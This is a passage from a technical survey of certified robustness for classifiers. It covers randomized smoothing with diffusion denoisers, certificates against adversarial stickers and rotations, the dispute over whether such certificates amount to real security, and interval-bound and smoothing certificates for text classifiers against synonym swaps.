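The number of noisy copies, *n*, limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all *n* copies get the same label, the lower limit on that label's probability is α<sup>1/*n*</sup>, where α is the tolerated error, so the certified radius cannot exceed σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(α<sup>1/*n*</sup>). For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, this cap is 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000. Each tenfold increase in copies raises the cap by less than the one before. The cap would apply even to a base model that gave every picture the same label, although its true radius is infinite.

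A service that needs only a label, without a radius, can use far fewer noisy copies. It returns the label with the most votes, or abstains if that label isn't clearly ahead. If 100 votes are split between two labels and the tolerated error is 0.1%, the leading label needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that the system abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

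An attacker can exploit abstention by making a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. This may bring the vote close to even, and the system will then often decline to answer. The certificate guarantees that the smoothed model's label will not change, but it does not guarantee that a finite sample of votes will be decisive enough to return that label. This may be acceptable for a content filter that sends unclear cases to a person, but it is a harder problem for a vehicle that needs an answer immediately.

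Hu and colleagues object that a false certificate is always possible, so smoothing is unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute. At an error rate of 0.1%, a service that certified a million pictures a day could issue up to about 1,000 false certificates a day. But with 100,000 unanimous votes and σ = 0.5, cutting the tolerated error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the certified radius only from 1.91 to 1.82. The objection therefore rules out smoothing only for uses that cannot accept any error rate above zero, and those uses require deterministic methods.

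### Putting a denoiser in front

The theorem holds for any base model, but a poor one gets few votes for the correct label. In a picture of 150,528 numbers, noise with σ = 0.5 has a total length of about 194, more than 160 times the radius of 1.16 that it can certify. An ordinary classifier mislabels most pictures this noisy because it wasn't trained on them. Cohen and colleagues therefore followed Lecuyer and colleagues in training the base model on noisy pictures. On 500 ImageNet pictures, they reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At radius 3.0, certified accuracy was 12%.

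In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise from pictures, in front of an unmodified classifier. The smoothing theorem applies unchanged, because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base model. Their own denoisers gave a certified accuracy of only 33% at radius 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced them with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Diffusion models learn to denoise pictures at every noise level, so the team only had to find the step whose noise level matched σ and rescale the picture to suit. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from a previous best of 57% to 71.1%, without any new training.

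Here the diffusion model removes all the noise in a single step, whereas it generates pictures in many steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one. Using many steps gives sharper pictures, but the fresh noise destroys information about the original, which the model replaces with invented details. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better on the blurrier single-step versions. They also found that training the denoiser on a broad range of noise levels helps. On CIFAR-10 pictures with σ = 0.5, a classifier was right 60.1% of the time when the noise was removed by a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3% of the time when it was removed by a standard diffusion model.

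At high noise, even a single denoising step can turn one object into another. At radius 3.0, which needs σ = 1, the diffusion method certified 13.1% of pictures, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier network. Researchers have tried to fix this by adapting the classifier, in nearly opposite ways. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to identify denoised pictures that have lost their subject, and leaves them out of further training. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) instead look for the noise that leaves denoised pictures hardest to classify, and train on those pictures.

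In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) merged the denoiser and the classifier into one network. They trained it to represent a picture the same way at neighbouring noise levels, and then to label noisy pictures directly, so the large diffusion model doesn't have to run for every vote. With 10,000 noisy copies, their basic model certified a picture in 6 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 52 seconds for the diffusion method, and had a higher certified accuracy at every radius they tested. The table includes their deeper model, which takes 1 minute 41 seconds with 100,000 copies.

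| ImageNet results | Pictures tested | Highest clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues, 2018 | – | 33% | 16% | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 500 | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – |
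| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 79% | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row has the highest certified accuracies but the weakest evidence, because the method was tested on only 100 pictures. It certified 74 of them at radius 0.5, which gives a 95% interval of about 64% to 82%. The diffusion method with an ordinarily fine-tuned classifier certified 68 of the same pictures, six fewer. The methods are also hard to compare because they were tested with different classifiers. Carlini and colleagues used one with 305 million parameters and certified 71.1% at radius 0.5, but when Lei and colleagues repeated the method with a much smaller classifier, they certified 61.0%.

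Smoothing nevertheless certifies far more pictures than the deterministic methods at this scale. The best Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues certifies 22.4% of ImageNet pictures at radius 1, less than half the figure in any row of the table from 2022 or later. But it needs only one run per picture, and its certificates have no sampling error.

### Choosing the noise level

No single system achieves all the figures in a row of the table, because the best noise level depends on the radius. Adding more noise increases the largest radius that can be certified, but it also hides the details that distinguish similar objects. The diffusion method with σ = 0.25 certifies 71.1% of pictures at radius 0.5 and none at radius 1.0. With σ = 1 it certifies 29.5% at radius 2.0, but its clean accuracy drops from 82.8% to 60.0%.

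One remedy is to choose the noise level separately for each picture, but the proof fails if an attacker can alter the picture so that the system picks a different level. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate still holds if the chosen level is the same throughout the certified region. The method uses a second smoothed model to choose the level. This model has its own certified radius, within which its choice cannot change, and the smaller of the two radii applies to the final label. The two models' error rates add up, and certification takes about 60% longer. The team also wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

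The gain in accuracy is modest so far. On ImageNet, the system of Sun and colleagues reaches a certified accuracy of 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. It beats an earlier adaptive method at the two smaller radii, but the diffusion method does better with a fixed σ of 0.5 at every tested radius up to 1.5, and with a fixed σ of 1 at 2.0. The adaptive system is a compromise for users who want one system that gives some protection at every radius.

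Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, also adapt their method to the image, and their proof returns to differential privacy. Lecuyer, one of the team, began with a single layer of noise in earlier work. The team now analyses a sequence of denoising steps as private computations, each of which may depend on the results of earlier ones. They report gains in clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

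### What the radius means for a large picture

As with the Lipschitz certificates, a Euclidean radius allows very little change per number if the attacker may alter the whole picture. For a picture of 150,528 numbers, a radius of 0.5 guarantees stability only for changes of up to 0.5/√150,528 per number, or about a third of one step on the usual 0–255 scale. Since stored pictures use whole steps, an attacker within this radius could change about one number in nine by a single step.

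The standard threat model for small pictures allows each colour value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. Covering such changes on ImageNet would require a Euclidean radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius can be at most 3.81σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2. That is more than three times the whole range from black to white, which is too much noise for any classifier to recognise the picture.

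Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed that other kinds of noise cannot do much better than Gaussian noise if they affect each number independently and in the same way. For a picture of *d* numbers, the largest change per number that smoothing with such noise can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*, as it does for Gaussian noise. Uniform noise is worse, because its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/*d*.

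The proof uses a base model that depends only on the sum of all the numbers in the picture. Random noise mostly cancels out in a sum. With σ = 0.5, the noise in the sum of 150,528 numbers has a standard deviation of only 194. An attacker who brightens every number by one step moves the sum by 590, because these changes all add up. This shift of three standard deviations is enough to overturn a 99% vote.

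This is a limit on what vote shares can prove. Real classifiers do not just add up pixels, and a smoothed model may well withstand changes far beyond its certificate. Cohen and colleagues also point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise. A 224-by-224 picture has 16 times as many pixels as a 56-by-56 version of the same scene, and averaging each block of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. The larger picture can therefore take about four times as much noise before it becomes equally hard to recognise. The certified radius then also grows fourfold, which offsets the factor of √16 by which the guarantee per pixel would otherwise shrink. That guarantee therefore stays small, but it need not vanish as pictures get larger.

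Smoothing certifies only small changes to large pictures, but it still does better on them than bound propagation. An ImageNet certificate needs a radius of 1.52 to cover a change of one step in every number, and Lei and colleagues certify 40.0% of pictures at 1.5. For the same one-step change, Kaulen and colleagues found a best certified accuracy of 30.67% on Tiny ImageNet, which has fewer categories and much smaller pictures. Bound propagation does better at 8 steps, certifying about a third of CIFAR-10 pictures, whereas smoothing offers no guarantee on ImageNet.

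### What it costs to use

The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so an operator who tests that model but then runs the base model once per picture to save money has no guarantee. In some uses, the smoothed model can't replace the base model. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) gives the example of physics simulations, where the output must match the original model's.

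An uncertified label typically takes about 100 runs of the base model, and a certified one takes 10,000 to 100,000. On the hardware that Cohen and colleagues used in 2019, a label took 0.15 seconds and a certificate took 110 seconds. A developer could certify a few hundred test pictures in advance and then use the faster, uncertified labels in service. This estimates how often the system is robust, but it does not show whether the label for a particular new picture is robust. A certificate issued in service does show this, even if an attacker has already altered the picture. If every picture within a distance of 0.5 of the received one gets the same label, so does the original, provided the attacker changed it by less than 0.5.

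*RRISE* (2026) still describes the sampling as an obstacle wherever speed matters. Using fewer noisy copies for clear-cut pictures reduces it. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) instead avoids sampling by calculating the effect of the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. Its guarantee depends on that approximation, whereas the original theorem assumes nothing about the network.

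Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, weaken the guarantee instead. Their system approves or rejects a picture after a single noisy run, for example by checking whether the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. They use a sample of unlabelled pictures to set the threshold so that, on average, at most a chosen share of future pictures are approved even though an attack has changed their label. In their ImageNet test, with this share at 5% and a radius of only 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of pictures with 2,000 runs per picture. The single-run check approved 56.11% with 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label. A combined version, which uses the full procedure whenever the single-run check rejects a picture, approved 72.35% with 829 runs.

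The attacker may still choose the worst change to each picture, but the 5% is an average over pictures. Some kinds of picture could fail much more often, and an attacker who can choose which picture to submit could look for them. This check is therefore better suited to a service that wants to limit its overall rate of successful attacks than to one that has to protect every decision.

The theorem also does not account for rounding in the program that runs. An attacker might exploit these small errors to produce false certificates, like those Murray found in Lipschitz methods. Ordinary evaluations do not account for this risk, and *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) explicitly claims no protection against it.

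Because the method needs only votes, it extends easily to new kinds of model. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies it to models that answer questions about pictures, but certifies them only against changes to the picture. Gaussian noise cannot be added to the words of the question, so certificates for text use other random changes, such as masking or deleting words.

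## Image classifiers certified against stickers and rotations, and the dispute over their worth

Bound propagation and Gaussian smoothing guard against faint changes spread across a whole picture. Someone who wants to fool a self-driving car is more likely to put a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels completely. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) describes stickers that made a model read a stop sign as a speed limit of 45. A sticker of 32 by 32 pixels can change a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels by a Euclidean distance of about 55, while the ImageNet tests of Gaussian smoothing stop at a radius of 3.

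Certificates against stickers therefore assume a limit on the area an attacker can change, instead of on the distance between the original and altered pictures. The usual threat model allows one square "adversarial patch" with any content, anywhere in the picture. Researchers most often test a patch covering about 2% of the picture, which is 32 by 32 pixels in this example.

### Hiding most of the picture

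In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi adapted randomized smoothing to attackers who can change a few pixels by any amount. Their system hides all but a small random set of pixels instead of adding noise, then classifies what remains. It repeats this many times, and each result counts as a vote for a label. A changed pixel can affect a vote only if it is visible. If the system keeps 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 picture for each vote, an attacker who changes 8 pixels will have at least one of them visible in about 33% of the votes. Even if the attacker changes all of those votes, a label that started with more than 83% keeps its majority.

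A sticker of 5 by 5 pixels defeats this scheme, because part of it is visible in about 72% of the votes. Levine and Feizi developed a version without randomness that exploits the fact that a sticker's pixels all lie together. It shows the classifier one vertical band of the picture at a time, for example four pixels wide. If a band that runs off the right edge continues on the left, there are only 32 possible bands, so the system can classify all of them.

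A sticker five pixels wide overlaps eight bands, wherever it is. It can switch each of those bands' votes from the leading label to a rival, so the label is safe if it leads by more than 16 votes. With 25 votes for "stop" and 7 for "speed limit", an attacker can at most reduce the result to 17 against 15. This certificate holds with certainty because the system counts every vote instead of sampling.

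The method's weakness is that a narrow band often shows too little of the picture to identify anything. On ImageNet, it classified 44.4% of unaltered pictures correctly and certified 14.0% against a sticker covering 2% of the image. ViP, a 2022 method that builds on the same idea with a vision transformer, reached 70.8% and 41.4% respectively.

### Two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead hides a small part of the picture and leaves the rest visible. If a mask covers the whole sticker, the attacker cannot influence the result, and an ordinary classifier can usually recognise the object from what remains. Nobody knows where the sticker is, so the system tries masks all over the picture.

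The masks must be placed so that at least one covers the whole sticker, wherever it is. For stickers up to 32 pixels wide on a picture 224 pixels wide, PatchCleanser can use masks 64 pixels wide that start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A sticker that starts at column 32 or earlier ends at column 63 or earlier, so it fits within the width of the first mask. One that starts between columns 33 and 65 fits within the second, and so on across the picture. In general, masks of width *m* placed every *s* pixels cover any sticker up to *m* − *s* + 1 pixels wide. Using the same positions vertically gives a grid of 36 square masks, at least one of which must cover the sticker.

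The system still has to find out which mask that is. It proceeds as follows:

1. The classifier labels the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, the system returns that label.
2. Otherwise, the system takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in the grid to it in turn. If all the resulting labels match the label under the original mask alone, the system returns that label.
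3. If no minority label passes this test, the system returns the majority label.

Xiang and colleagues certify a test picture by checking that the classifier labels the unaltered picture correctly under all 666 pairs of masks, including each mask paired with itself. If the check succeeds, no sticker of the permitted size can make the system answer wrongly.

This holds because at least one mask covers the sticker, and the classifier gives the right label under that mask. The 36 labels therefore cannot all be the same wrong label. A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because that round also adds the covering mask, which restores the right label. If the majority label is wrong, the right label is in the minority, and it passes the second round because every pair of masks that includes the covering mask gives the right label.

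On ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of pictures against a sticker covering 2% of the picture. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below that of the same classifier without a defence. Each picture took about 0.67 seconds. Using fewer, larger masks reduced the time to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. Bound propagation had produced the first certificates against stickers in 2019, but its training required too much computation for large pictures. On CIFAR-10, with a sticker covering 2.4% of the picture, bound propagation certified 30.8% of pictures, while PatchCleanser certified 89.1%.

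The guarantee depends on the assumed size, shape and number of stickers. When Xiang and colleagues allowed a sticker to cover a quarter of an ImageNet picture, certified accuracy fell to 20.5%. On a sample of 500 pictures, they certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the picture, 49.8% against any rectangle of that area, and 45.8% against two such squares.

### Traffic signs and newer methods

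Masks cause more trouble when a small detail decides the label. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, with a sticker covering 2.4% of the picture. With a normally trained network, the system labelled 96.1% of unaltered signs correctly but certified only 4.8%. Each mask hides almost 9% of the picture, enough to cover the symbol in the middle, and the speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike without their digits. Saxena and colleagues then trained the network on signs hidden by random pairs of the same masks. This raised certified accuracy to 60.0% and lowered accuracy on unaltered signs to 93.7%. The certificate stayed valid because they did not change the masks or the voting. They tested the system on 2,000 digital pictures but did not test it with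 printed stickers.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher ImageNet figure, certifying 75.5% of pictures against a 2% sticker with a single round of masks. However, this is not a certified accuracy without a further proof, because the paper's theorems concern the placement and number of the masks and do not show that the system's vote returns the right label. The masks are placed so that exactly six of them cover any sticker. If the masks give different labels, the system returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. If the six covering masks and one other mask all give the right label, that label appears seven times, so the system can return a majority label that the attacker controls.

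Detecting a sticker is easier than recovering the right label, because the system may raise a warning instead of answering. HiCert, the method in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), certifies detection for 73.6% of ImageNet images, but an attacker can still force a warning every time.

PatchCleanser's certificates also apply only to test pictures that are known to be unaltered. A service receives pictures that may already carry a sticker, and it doesn't know their right labels. It could still check all pairs of masks, using the base model's label for the whole picture instead. But *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the original picture passed this check, a version with a sticker that changes the base model's label always fails it. When a mask covers the sticker, the model gives the original label again, which disagrees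 with its label for the whole picture. PatchCleanser may still recover the right label, but it cannot certify that label.

MRCert solves this with up to four masks at a time. It has to allow for two stickers, one that may already be there and one that an attacker could add. Zhou and colleagues put 16-by-16-pixel stickers on 500 ImageNet pictures. Among those that fooled the base model, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1%. With 32-by-32-pixel stickers, it did so for 24.8%. The stricter conditions lower its certified accuracy on unaltered pictures, as the table shows.

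| Method (ImageNet, 2% sticker) | What it guarantees | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi's bands, 2020 | Right label | 44.4% | 14.0% | Xiang and colleagues |
| PatchCleanser, 2021 | Right label | 83.9% | 62.1% | Xiang and colleagues |
| ViP, 2022 | Right label | 70.8% | 41.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
| HiCert, 2025 | Right label or a warning | – | 73.6% | *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* |
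| MRCert, 2026 | Right label; can also certify altered pictures | 81.3% | 39.5% | Zhou and colleagues |

### Rotations and shifts

A camera rarely sees a sign perfectly upright, but neither small radii nor masks cover a picture turned by a few degrees. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many copies of a picture, each turned by a random angle. The formula from Gaussian smoothing then gives a radius in degrees. If the angles have a standard deviation of 30° and 99% of the copies get the same label, the radius is about 70°.

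The proof requires rotations to add up, so that turning a picture by 10° and then by 5° gives the same result as turning it by 15°. This is true in geometry but not for stored pictures. After a turn, the new pixels fall between the old ones, so the program interpolates, usually by taking a weighted average of the four nearest old pixels, and then rounds the result to a whole brightness level. A picture turned by 10° and back again comes out slightly blurred. Shifting a picture by a fraction of a pixel causes the same problem.

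Fischer and colleagues measure this error as the Euclidean distance between the picture rotated twice and the picture rotated once by the total angle. If the classifier is stable under every change of that size, the error cannot affect the label and the proof holds again. They get this stability from ordinary Gaussian smoothing, which needs a separate set of noisy copies for each rotated copy. One CIFAR-10 test used 200 rotated copies with 10,000 noisy versions each, or two million runs of the base model per picture.

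The guarantee depends on how well the system can limit the error, and Fischer and colleagues offer three versions:

- **Heuristic.** The system ignores the error, so it proves nothing, but it works well in tests. The team tried 100 random rotations of up to 30° on each CIFAR-10 picture and kept the most damaging. This cut the base model's accuracy from 91% to 26%, while the smoothed model still scored 85%.
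- **Distributional.** The system uses a limit estimated from training pictures, which holds for at least 99% of pictures of the same kind. On CIFAR-10, it certified the right label for 56% of test pictures, with a median radius of about 25°. On a ten-category version of ImageNet, it did so for 73%, and for at least half of these the certificate covered the full 30°. To save time on ImageNet, however, the team estimated the error from ten random rotations instead of the worst one, so those certificates hold only against attackers who also choose at random.
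- **Individual.** The system calculates a limit for the particular picture it receives, which an attacker may already have turned. The team tested this on handwritten digits turned by up to 10°. The system labelled 98% of the attacked digits correctly and certified 76% of those, taking about 46 seconds per picture.

The individual guarantee takes extra work because rotating a picture back does not restore the original. With small pixel changes, the original lies within the certified distance of the altered picture, so a certificate for one covers the other. For rotations, the system has to work out the range of values each pixel of the original could have had, for every angle the attacker may have used, and then find an upper limit on the interpolation error across all these possible originals.

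### Whether the certificates give security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may amount to "security theater". Their main objection starts from the fact that a wrong label can be certified too. A certified radius is only a safe distance from the nearest change of label, though researchers often describe it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example. The certificate looks the same whether that change might be an attack on a genuine, correctly labelled picture or might restore the right label to a picture that an attacker has already altered.

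Their example is a classifier that gives every picture the same label. With a constant score of 0.75 and σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula would give every picture a radius of 0.34. This is a fair objection to relying on a certificate for a single picture, but not to certified accuracy. The classifier's certified accuracy on ImageNet, with 1,000 equally common categories, would be 0.1%.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) partly answers the point about attacked pictures with a theorem. If an attacker can change a picture by at most ε, and a service accepts only pictures it can certify to a radius of at least ε, every accepted picture gets the same label as its original. An attacked picture with a new label can still have a certificate, but its radius must be smaller than the distance the attacker moved the picture. For example, an attacker might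 move a "stop" picture by 1.2, and the system might certify the result as "speed limit" to a radius of 0.4. A service that requires a radius of 0.3 would accept the attacked picture, but one that requires 1.2 would reject it.

The objection therefore applies to anyone who treats a certificate of any size as a sign that a picture is genuine. It is much weaker where there is good reason to believe that attackers will stay within the limit ε. For faint noise there is often no such reason, because an attacker who can edit the file can usually change it by 1.2 as easily as by 0.3. A limit on stickers is more believable, since a large sticker on a road sign is conspicuous. Even then, the theorem guarantees only the label that the original would have received, which may be wrong.

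Cullen and colleagues also warn that radii can guide an attacker. If a picture has a radius of 0.5, every attempt within that distance will fail, so the attacker can start searching just outside it. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This is a sensible and easy precaution, but revealing the radii doesn't weaken the guarantee, because no information helps an attacker inside the radius. Secrecy also achieves little against an attacker who has a copy of the model and can calculate the radii.

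The main argument for certification is that it ends the cycle of researchers proposing defences and others breaking them. Mangal and colleagues prove that, if changes of size ε never alter the true label, a model's certified accuracy is a lower limit on its accuracy under any attack of that size, including attacks nobody has invented yet. This is a real advantage given how many uncertified defences have failed, and Cullen and colleagues accept that even partial guarantees can improve security.

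But a certificate ends the cycle only for the kind of change it covers. An attacker who cannot succeed with faint noise can try a sticker or a rotation. Mangal and colleagues respond that stability under small changes is a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses, and that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person". A second network could judge whether two pictures look alike, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. These arguments justify certifying small changes first, but such a certificate gives no protection against other kinds of change.

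Mangal and colleagues also dispute the common belief that robustness must reduce accuracy. If pictures with different true labels are always at least 2ε apart, as earlier work found in standard datasets, a boundary can run between the categories without coming closer than ε to any picture. In a one-dimensional example, all cats are at 0 and all dogs are at 1. The function 0.5 − *x* is positive for cats and negative for dogs, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. Dividing its absolute value at either point by that constant gives 0.5, exactly the distance to the boundary, so this classifier is accurate, robust and easy to certify. Leino, one of the team, had proved that such a function exists for any data separated in this way.

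The proof does not show that training can find the function, and Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the function may require a much larger network. Hu and colleagues' two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network labels 57.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while ordinary classifiers exceed 80%. So for faint noise, the trade-off may not be fundamental, but it is still large in practice. For stickers, PatchCleanser loses almost no clean accuracy on ImageNet, but the assumption that categories are separate can fail. A sticker that covers the digits can turn a 30 sign and an 80 sign into the same picture, so no classifier can label both correctly.

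## Text classifiers certified against synonyms

The first certificates for neural networks that read text appeared in 2019. They cover classifiers that give a passage one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The certificate guarantees that an attacker cannot change the label by replacing any number of words with synonyms from a fixed list.

### From pixels to words

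Text has no direct counterpart to the distance between two images, because a word cannot change slightly as a pixel can. Counting changed letters is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. "The film is now funny" and "The film is not funny" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings, while turning "film" into "movie" takes five edits and keeps the meaning the same. Counting changed words has the same problem, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

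Researchers instead list the permitted substitutes for each word. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) adapts its list from an earlier attack. The method uses word vectors, or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors, which can put "good" close to "bad", so it uses vectors adjusted to keep opposites apart. Each word's substitutes are its nearest neighbours, up to eight, minus any that are too improbable in the sentence according to a language model.

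Even short texts have too many versions to test one by one. A 20-word sentence with eight substitutes per word has 9<sup>20</sup> versions, or about 10<sup>19</sup>. For reviews in IMDB, a standard set of film reviews, Jia and colleagues put the median at 10<sup>31</sup> versions and the maximum at 10<sup>271</sup>.

Giving synonyms the same vector would be a simple way to ensure that swapping them has no effect, but it would also merge words with different meanings, because a synonym of a synonym would need that vector too. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 would share one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

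### A box around each word

Jia and colleagues instead use the smallest box that contains the vectors of a word and all its substitutes. If vectors had only two numbers, with "best" at (0.9, 0.6), "better" at (0.7, 0.4) and "finest" at (0.8, 0.2), the box would run from 0.7 to 0.9 in the first number and from 0.2 to 0.6 in the second. A 20-word sentence needs only 20 boxes, and interval bound propagation passes them through the network as it does for images.

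The box also contains points that don't correspond to any word. Suppose a classifier subtracts each word's second number from its first, adds up the results, and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. "Best" and "better" each contribute 0.3 and "finest" contributes 0.6, but the corner (0.7, 0.6) would contribute only 0.1. If the next word can be "films", which contributes 0, or "movies", which contributes −0.2, the lowest total from actual words is 0.1, so no substitution changes the label. The lowest total from the boxes is −0.1, so the method cannot certify the label.

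To reduce this waste, Jia and colleagues add a trainable layer that transforms each vector before the method draws the box. In the example, a layer that did the subtraction first would give the exact range, 0.3 to 0.6. Without the layer, or with the boxes drawn before it, they could certify at most 52.2% of the reviews they used for development.

They train the network on a mixture of ordinary and worst-case loss, as Gowal and colleagues did for images. The table compares this with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds four randomly altered copies of each text to the training data. In SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker may change only the second. The IMDB figures are for a convolutional network, and the SNLI figures are for a simpler model that adds up the word vectors of each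 sentence.

| Training | IMDB, accuracy under attack | IMDB, certified | SNLI, accuracy under attack | SNLI, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

For each dataset, the share of texts labelled correctly in every version lies between the two figures. For the interval-trained network on IMDB, it is between 74.2% and 75.0%. For data augmentation, it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, because a stronger attack might do more damage and the bounds are loose for networks not trained with them.

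Certified training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking the same reviews took over three hours.

In parallel work, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, certified classifiers against a limited number of swaps. Boxes are too loose for this because they let every word change at once. For up to three swaps, the team took the vectors of every version of the text with a single swap, moved each three times as far from the original text's vector, and enclosed the resulting vectors. They certified against typos in the same way, treating a typo as a letter replaced by one of its neighbours on the keyboard.

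The sentences were short enough to test every altered version, up to 5,136 per sentence for three synonym substitutions and about 1.4 million for three typos. An adversarially trained network kept 74.9% accuracy against a standard typo attack but only 25.8% in the exhaustive test. The interval-trained network scored 73.1% on both. With synonyms, which allow far fewer versions, the two networks were nearly equal in the exhaustive test, at 74.6% and 76.5%.

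### Why attention and depth loosen the bounds

The networks in these experiments were shallow. Each additional layer adds error to the intervals, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds become useless on BERT because they grow exponentially with depth.

BERT is a transformer, and its attention layers make certification harder still. For each word, attention scores every word in the text by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. In an ordinary layer one factor in each pair is a fixed weight, but in attention both depend on the text, often on the same words, so both are uncertain. Interval arithmetic treats the factors as unrelated, so its range for their product can be too wide. For example, if *x* lies between −1 and 1, then *x* times *x* lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives −1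 to 1.

A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If two words each have a score between 0 and 1, either weight can be as high as 0.73. Interval bounds allow both to be 0.73 at once, even though the weights would then add up to 1.46.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verification method for transformers, which uses linear bounds and gives much tighter certificates than intervals do. When *q* and *k* both lie between 0 and 1, their product *qk* is at most *q* and also at most *k*, and both limits are linear. If *q* is 0.9 and *k* is 0.2, the second limit is much tighter, but the method always uses the first.

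*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the two. The smaller of *q* and *k* equals *q* − ReLU(*q* − *k*), so a verifier can use existing linear bounds for ReLUs and search for the best slopes, much as α-CROWN does. On 1,400 sentiment classification problems, this gave tighter results than the 2020 method in most cases but took more computing time. The ten models tested were small transformers and TinyBERT, a reduced version of BERT.

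*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) addresses the second step. Its authors prove that a softmax-weighted average is lowest when each score is at either the minimum or maximum of its range. With *n* words there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> such combinations, but after sorting the words by the values being averaged, only about *n* need checking. This gives the tightest bound possible from the score ranges alone. They tested the method on image models, so its benefit for text is unmeasured.

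### Voting over random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) adapts randomized smoothing, which does not require bounding the network. It replaces each word with one chosen at random from a set of related words, classifies the resulting text, and repeats this many times, counting each classification as a vote.

The certificate depends on how much a word's set overlaps with the sets of its synonyms. Suppose two such sets have 100 words each and share 98. The random replacements for a word and for its synonym can then be matched so that they agree 98% of the time. If an attacker swaps ten such words for synonyms, the randomised versions of the original and altered texts are identical with probability 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%, so each label's share of the vote can change by at most 18 percentage points. The leading label could lose 18 points and its rival gain 18, so a lead of 37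 points is safe. With an overlap of 90%, each share could change by 65 points, and no lead is large enough to guarantee the result.

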